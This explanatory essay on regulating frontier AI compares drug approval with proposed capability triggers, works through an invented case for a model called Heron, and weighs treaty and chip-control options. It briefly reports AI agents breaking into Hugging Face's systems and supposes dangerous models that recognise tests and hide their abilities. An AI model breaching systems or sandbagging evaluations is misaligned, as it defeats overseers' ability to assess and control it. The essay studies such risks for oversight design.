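In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the US Congress that AI needed a regulator like the FDA. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators that a new agency should license the most capable systems and be able to take their licences away. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Altman's proposal alongside a warning from the critics Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson that FDA-style licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". Researchers have since asked whether AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work.

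### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe drug approval as a combination of two powers. The regulator can make a company test its product, and it can use the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Companies test carefully because they need the approval. They also earn most from their newest drugs, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with a regulator whose approval they will soon need again.

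Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that allow this to work for medicines:

- the regulator can identify the product, usually a particular molecule
- it knows which companies are developing such products
- scientists know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it does
- outsiders can see that a trial is taking place
- a company can hardly sell an unapproved drug in secret, because doctors and insurers would have to cooperate

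AI meets these conditions only partly. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. The regulator therefore has to decide which changes create a new product. The Commission's rule of thumb sets the threshold at a third of the original training computation, which is clear but misses small changes with large effects.

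An abandoned drug is also harmless on the shelf, but a thief could copy and use an AI model that its developer never released. Approval before sale may therefore come too late, and Carpenter and Ezell ask whether large training runs should need approval too.

The uses of a general-purpose model are open-ended. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, since a regulator can check whether, for example, a tool for reading X-rays works. It doubts that anyone can list the possible harms of the general-purpose models underneath in advance, and suggests looking at how financial regulators treat systemic risk. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis and did not test for a large enough fall in house prices.

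A capability trigger avoids some of this difficulty because it concerns one named ability, but it does not protect against dangers that nobody thought to name.

AI also has no settled equivalent of a clinical trial. Drug side effects usually occur often enough for statisticians to estimate their frequency, but nobody can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe that way. Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, along with the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and release.

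### Replies to the objections

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug regulation also began without most of the conditions on their list. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale, but drugs did not need review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Pharmacology and statistics developed alongside the law. Regulators might similarly learn from today's AI reporting duties what to ask for later. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in their argument, since the worst harm could occur before anyone has learned what to require.

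The AI Now Institute replies that approval rules create knowledge. Companies learned much of what we know about how drugs work because they needed the evidence to enter the market. If so, AI lacks settled tests partly because it has no approval rules. AI companies currently have little commercial reason to pay for a study that might show their product is dangerous.

Other authors have looked for a better precedent than medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws mainly on aircraft certification. The American aviation regulator approves a design with all its component parts, and separately approves the manufacture of copies. Approving the whole design helps to define the product, because a developer could submit an AI model together with its tools and safeguards as one design. Copying is easy for AI, since every copy of a model is identical, but frequent design changes are a difficulty, because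 AI developers make them much more often than aircraft makers do.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would be lawful in the United States and could be more flexible than older ones if Congress let agencies fill in the details. The AI Now Institute is more doubtful, because the Supreme Court has recently made it harder for agencies to regulate on their own initiative.

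The institute also stresses that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, while AI policy has concentrated on harm. A capability trigger excludes benefits by design, because a model's usefulness doesn't change whether it can help make a pathogen. Somebody still has to consider the benefits before switching the model off, which is a good reason to let scientists make the finding and a political body choose the response.

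### Who would declare a trigger

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, provide a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to halt progress toward AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The training run for Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, is more than ten times the threshold for the ban.

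The draft separates assessment from decision. A technical body coordinates restrictions and verification, and it can change the restrictions quickly. An Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, must approve those changes and can veto them. But the technical body would mainly count chips and computation. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Their rule avoids most arguments over test results, but it also stops many harmless models.

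*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual plan. AI developers would first notify their government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need permission, as companies do to launch a rocket. In that last stage, the same regulator would judge the argument and grant permission.

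The United Nations already has a body that only assesses, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, and the UN cannot review or change their findings. The panel's first brief concerned OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), stopping those agents is no assurance that people can reliably control more capable ones.

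The panel published the brief on 21 September, which shows that an international group can examine a particular case within months. But the panel could not have declared a trigger, because its reports must be "non-prescriptive" and cover only non-military AI. One member, Qinghua Lu, named medicine among the fields that manage danger with independent scrutiny and layers of safeguards, but warned that these practices may not be enough for AI agents.

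The EU's AI panel only partly separates the roles, because the AI Office also assesses models itself. According to the European Commission, the Office invited panel members in November to suggest topics for the panel's future work, which gives them some influence over what they examine.

Two official reports from November 2026 deal mainly with the powers and skills that assessors need. One is the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November in which the Commission's science and ethics advisers call for Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. They would let lower-risk uses advance faster and require stronger testing for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. The abstract does not name a body that would declare that a trigger has been reached.

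Two days later the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI. They include the lack of legal powers to gain access to models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of a power to stop. Because verification and stopping are separate items, Parliament could give them to different bodies.

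Campaigners have also suggested that a trigger might cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit it. Developers already use AI in their research, so governments would have to agree how much of the work AI may do, and with how little supervision, before the trigger applies.

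### A worked case

Suppose governments have agreed on a trigger for AI models that could help people make biological weapons. The trigger is met if at least a quarter of novices can complete a harmless laboratory task with a model's help, when almost none can complete it alone. The task requires the same skills as making a pathogen. Heron, a model already on sale, is tested in a new trial that its developer finishes on Monday 1 March 2027. In the trial, 12 of 40 novices succeed.

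The procedure below is invented, though it borrows several features from medicines:

| Step | Deadline | Vote | Reasons | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the result | 4 March | None | Full test record, including failed attempts | Heron stays on sale but may not help with laboratory work, and its weights stay private |
| Two national institutes test Heron | 3 April | None | Separate signed reports | The same restrictions |
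| International committee gives an opinion | 17 April | 8 of 15 members | Published opinion with named dissents | The same restrictions |
| Political body decides | 24 April | Two-thirds needed to reject the opinion | Written explanation of any departure | The committee's opinion, provisionally |

The whole case takes 54 days, compared with 397 for an ordinary medicine.

**The developer's report.** The three-day limit would not work if the developer could avoid a positive result by not running the trial. The agreement would therefore require the trial before release and after every major upgrade, and treat a missing result as positive. An institute could also open a case itself, so a developer could not block one by staying silent.

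**The institutes.** A trial of 40 people is too small to give a reliable answer. If Heron's true success rate were 30%, the trial would put it above the 25% line only about 80% of the time. If the true rate were 20%, it would still land above the line about 27% of the time. With 200 people, those chances would be about 95% and 5%. Each institute would have to recruit its 200 novices in advance, perhaps when the developer gives notice of a training run, because 30 days is too short to find them.

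Suppose Institute A records 62 successes out of 200 (31%) and Institute B records 44 (22%). Each institute writes its report before seeing the other's results, and both reports go to the committee. Neither institute can close the case alone. If the developer refuses them access, the committee may treat the trigger as met.

Committee members ask why the two institutes' results differ, and the developer has five of the 14 days to point out mistakes. The members learn that Institute B tested a version of Heron that could not interpret photographs. Many of Institute A's novices had shown Heron photographs to ask what had gone wrong with their experiment. The committee votes 10 to 5 that Heron meets the trigger when it can interpret photographs. The five dissenters want Institute B to repeat its trial first, and say so publicly under their own names.

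If the committee had found that Heron did not meet the trigger, the restrictions would have ended that day, unless a simple majority of governments voted for a single 30-day extension to allow a specified further test.

**The political body.** The governments now consider Heron's benefits. If hospitals use it to read images, for example, the governments could keep that function for approved users and withdraw it from everyone else. They may return the opinion once, for seven days, with specific questions. If they can't agree, the opinion stays in force, so a deadlock like the one over the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab would not leave the matter undecided.

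The developer can then ask for a re-examination by different assessors. The restrictions stay in place during the re-examination, so the developer has little to gain by prolonging it.

### Combining the layers

The rule for combining the layers can matter as much as their quality. Suppose a procedure has three independent layers, each of which confirms 90% of true triggers and 10% of false ones. These rates are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones.

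If all three layers must agree, they confirm 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of true triggers. If any one is enough, they miss a true trigger only when all three fail, which happens 0.1% of the time. If at least two must agree, they confirm 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%, where the first term covers the cases in which exactly two layers are right and the second those in which all three are. The same formulas, with 10% in place of 90%, give the false alarm rates.

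The last two columns apply the results to 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous:

| Layers that must confirm | True triggers confirmed | False triggers confirmed | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 27 | 1 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% | 3 | 25 |
| Any one | 99.9% | 27.1% | 0 | 244 |

Lowering the requirement from three confirmations to two would catch about 24 more dangerous models and halt about 24 more harmless ones. With these numbers, the change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is worse than halting a harmless one. Lowering it again to one would catch fewer than three more dangerous models and halt 219 more harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false halt. Some people would accept that ratio for a model that could help start a pandemic.

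The effect of requiring several bodies to agree depends on what they must agree on. In the medicines procedure, they must agree that a medicine is good enough to sell, so their caution protects patients. If they instead had to agree that an AI model was dangerous enough to halt, their caution would make it harder to halt the model.

The calculation assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes, but layers that share evidence can make the same ones. Suppose 5% of dangerous models look harmless to every layer, perhaps because they recognise the test and hide their ability. If each layer still catches 90% of all dangerous models, it must catch about 94.7% of the other 95%. Requiring two of three confirmations then catches 94.2% of dangerous models instead of 97.2%, so the share missed roughly doubles. Under the any-one rule, the share missed rises from 0.1% to 5%. Adding a fourth or fifth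 layer that relied on the same test would hardly help.

In the extreme case, every layer accepts the same report from the developer as true. All three rules then catch 90% of dangerous models, the same share as a single layer would. Carpenter and Ezell describe a similar situation, in which a regulator sees every test but still misses a danger because the tests failed to detect it.

Heron's case contains three measurements, one by the developer and one by each institute. The committee and the governments judge those measurements but add none of their own, so counting their judgments as two more independent layers would exaggerate the procedure's reliability. The committee can still discover why the measurements differ, as it did with the photographs. A rule that only counted results would have recorded two positives and one negative without showing which function was dangerous.

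### Restrict until cleared, or allow until declared

Designers also have to choose whether a model may be used before the layers have made a finding. If a model needs clearance from all three layers before release, one positive finding is enough to keep it off the market. By the figures above, this rule would stop 99.9% of dangerous models and 27.1% of harmless ones. If a model may stay in use until all three layers declare a trigger, the rule would stop only 72.9% of dangerous models and 0.1% of harmless ones. Requiring unanimity therefore blocks more harmless models when the default is no release, and misses more dangerous ones when the default is continued use.

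The main argument for restricting first is that regulators have the most power before release. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market, and that AI companies can treat fines as a budget item. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to carry out.

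The argument for allowing first is that false halts do a lot of damage. If Heron earned its developer €10 billion a year, taking it off the market for 54 days would cost about €1.5 billion in revenue. Hospitals and other businesses that had built Heron into their own products would have to find a replacement or do without. Researchers might lose months of work. A competitor outside the agreement could win customers who never came back. A few false halts might also make governments reluctant to enforce the next finding, even if it was correct.

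Scher and colleagues accept drawbacks of this kind, and theirs would be much larger because their treaty restricts a whole field. They concede that it would mean forgoing useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. They still prefer it because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. Someone who considers that outcome very unlikely would want a default that interferes less with ordinary use.

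A reasonable compromise is to base the default on how easily a mistake could be reversed, which is close to the approach of the Commission's advisers. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, so publication should wait for clearance. The first release of a model trained with far more computation than any before it should also wait. A model already in use could stay in use until the authorities found a trigger, with narrow temporary restrictions as soon as a test came back positive. Heron's developer lost only the laboratory function while the institutes worked, a much smaller loss than a complete halt.

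Under this compromise, a developer could avoid clearance by dividing a large upgrade into changes too small to require it. To prevent this, the rules would have to count all the changes since the last clearance together.

Neither default covers a model that its developer uses only internally. If the feared capability is recursive self-improvement, the danger could arise before the company has anything to sell, and a ban on sales would not prevent it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on training and internal use as a separate gap. For this kind of trigger, assessors would need access to the model during training, and the restriction would have to apply to training itself.

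### What is lost outside the EU

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), an international declaration of 9 November, opens by reaffirming a "common responsibility" for building safe AI. Turning that responsibility into a procedure would be harder among the world's governments than it was inside the EU, where much of what the central medicines procedure needed already existed when ministers created it.

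The EU has courts whose judgments bind governments, companies and the Commission. The maker of Orphacol could force the Commission to defend its refusal and then get the refusal annulled. Without such a court, a duty to give reasons has much less effect, because a government can give bad reasons without consequence. International courts also depend on the continued support of the countries they judge. The World Trade Organization's appeal body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments to it.

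A treaty could provide for arbitration, and its members could pass laws that let their own courts enforce the result. A developer could then sue in its own country's courts, but it is less clear who would sue if that country's government ignored a finding of danger.

The EU also has an executive that can decide when governments are divided. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a decision. If each government would accept 90% of correct findings, and they decided independently, both would accept 81% of them. If the developer's home country would accept only half, both would accept only 45%.

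The rule in Heron's case, under which a finding stands unless governments reject it, would help. If the same two countries both had to vote against a finding to stop it, they would block only 5% of correct findings (0.1 × 0.5). But a powerful country might refuse to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because they want quick decisions and think its membership should reflect where power over AI lies.

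Nuclear inspections show how a layered determination can work under these conditions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collect evidence, the agency's board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it in December 2006. Assessment and decision were clearly separate, but the sanctions came 15 months after the board's finding, and any of the council's five permanent members could have vetoed them.

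The EU's single market gives its decisions force. A company that defies a refusal loses access to about 450 million people, and it can't avoid the ban by moving its head office. The ban applies only inside the EU, which is tolerable for medicines, whose risks fall mainly on the people who take them. But a pathogen made with Heron's help in a country outside the agreement could still reach Europe.

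Carpenter and Ezell think that common rules matter far more for AI than for medicines, because laboratories might move to countries with lighter rules. The history of medicines is mildly encouraging. European drug rules were once weaker than American ones, and Europe tightened its rules instead of the United States relaxing its own, though this took decades.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would rely on control over chips, as the EU relies on control over its market. It would prohibit anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Members could also impose sanctions and restrict exports to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide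 enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

Chip controls can stop large training runs without any agreement about what a model can do. They are less useful once a model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it. They would also be much less effective if developers found ways to train dangerous models with a small number of ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could weaken their treaty.
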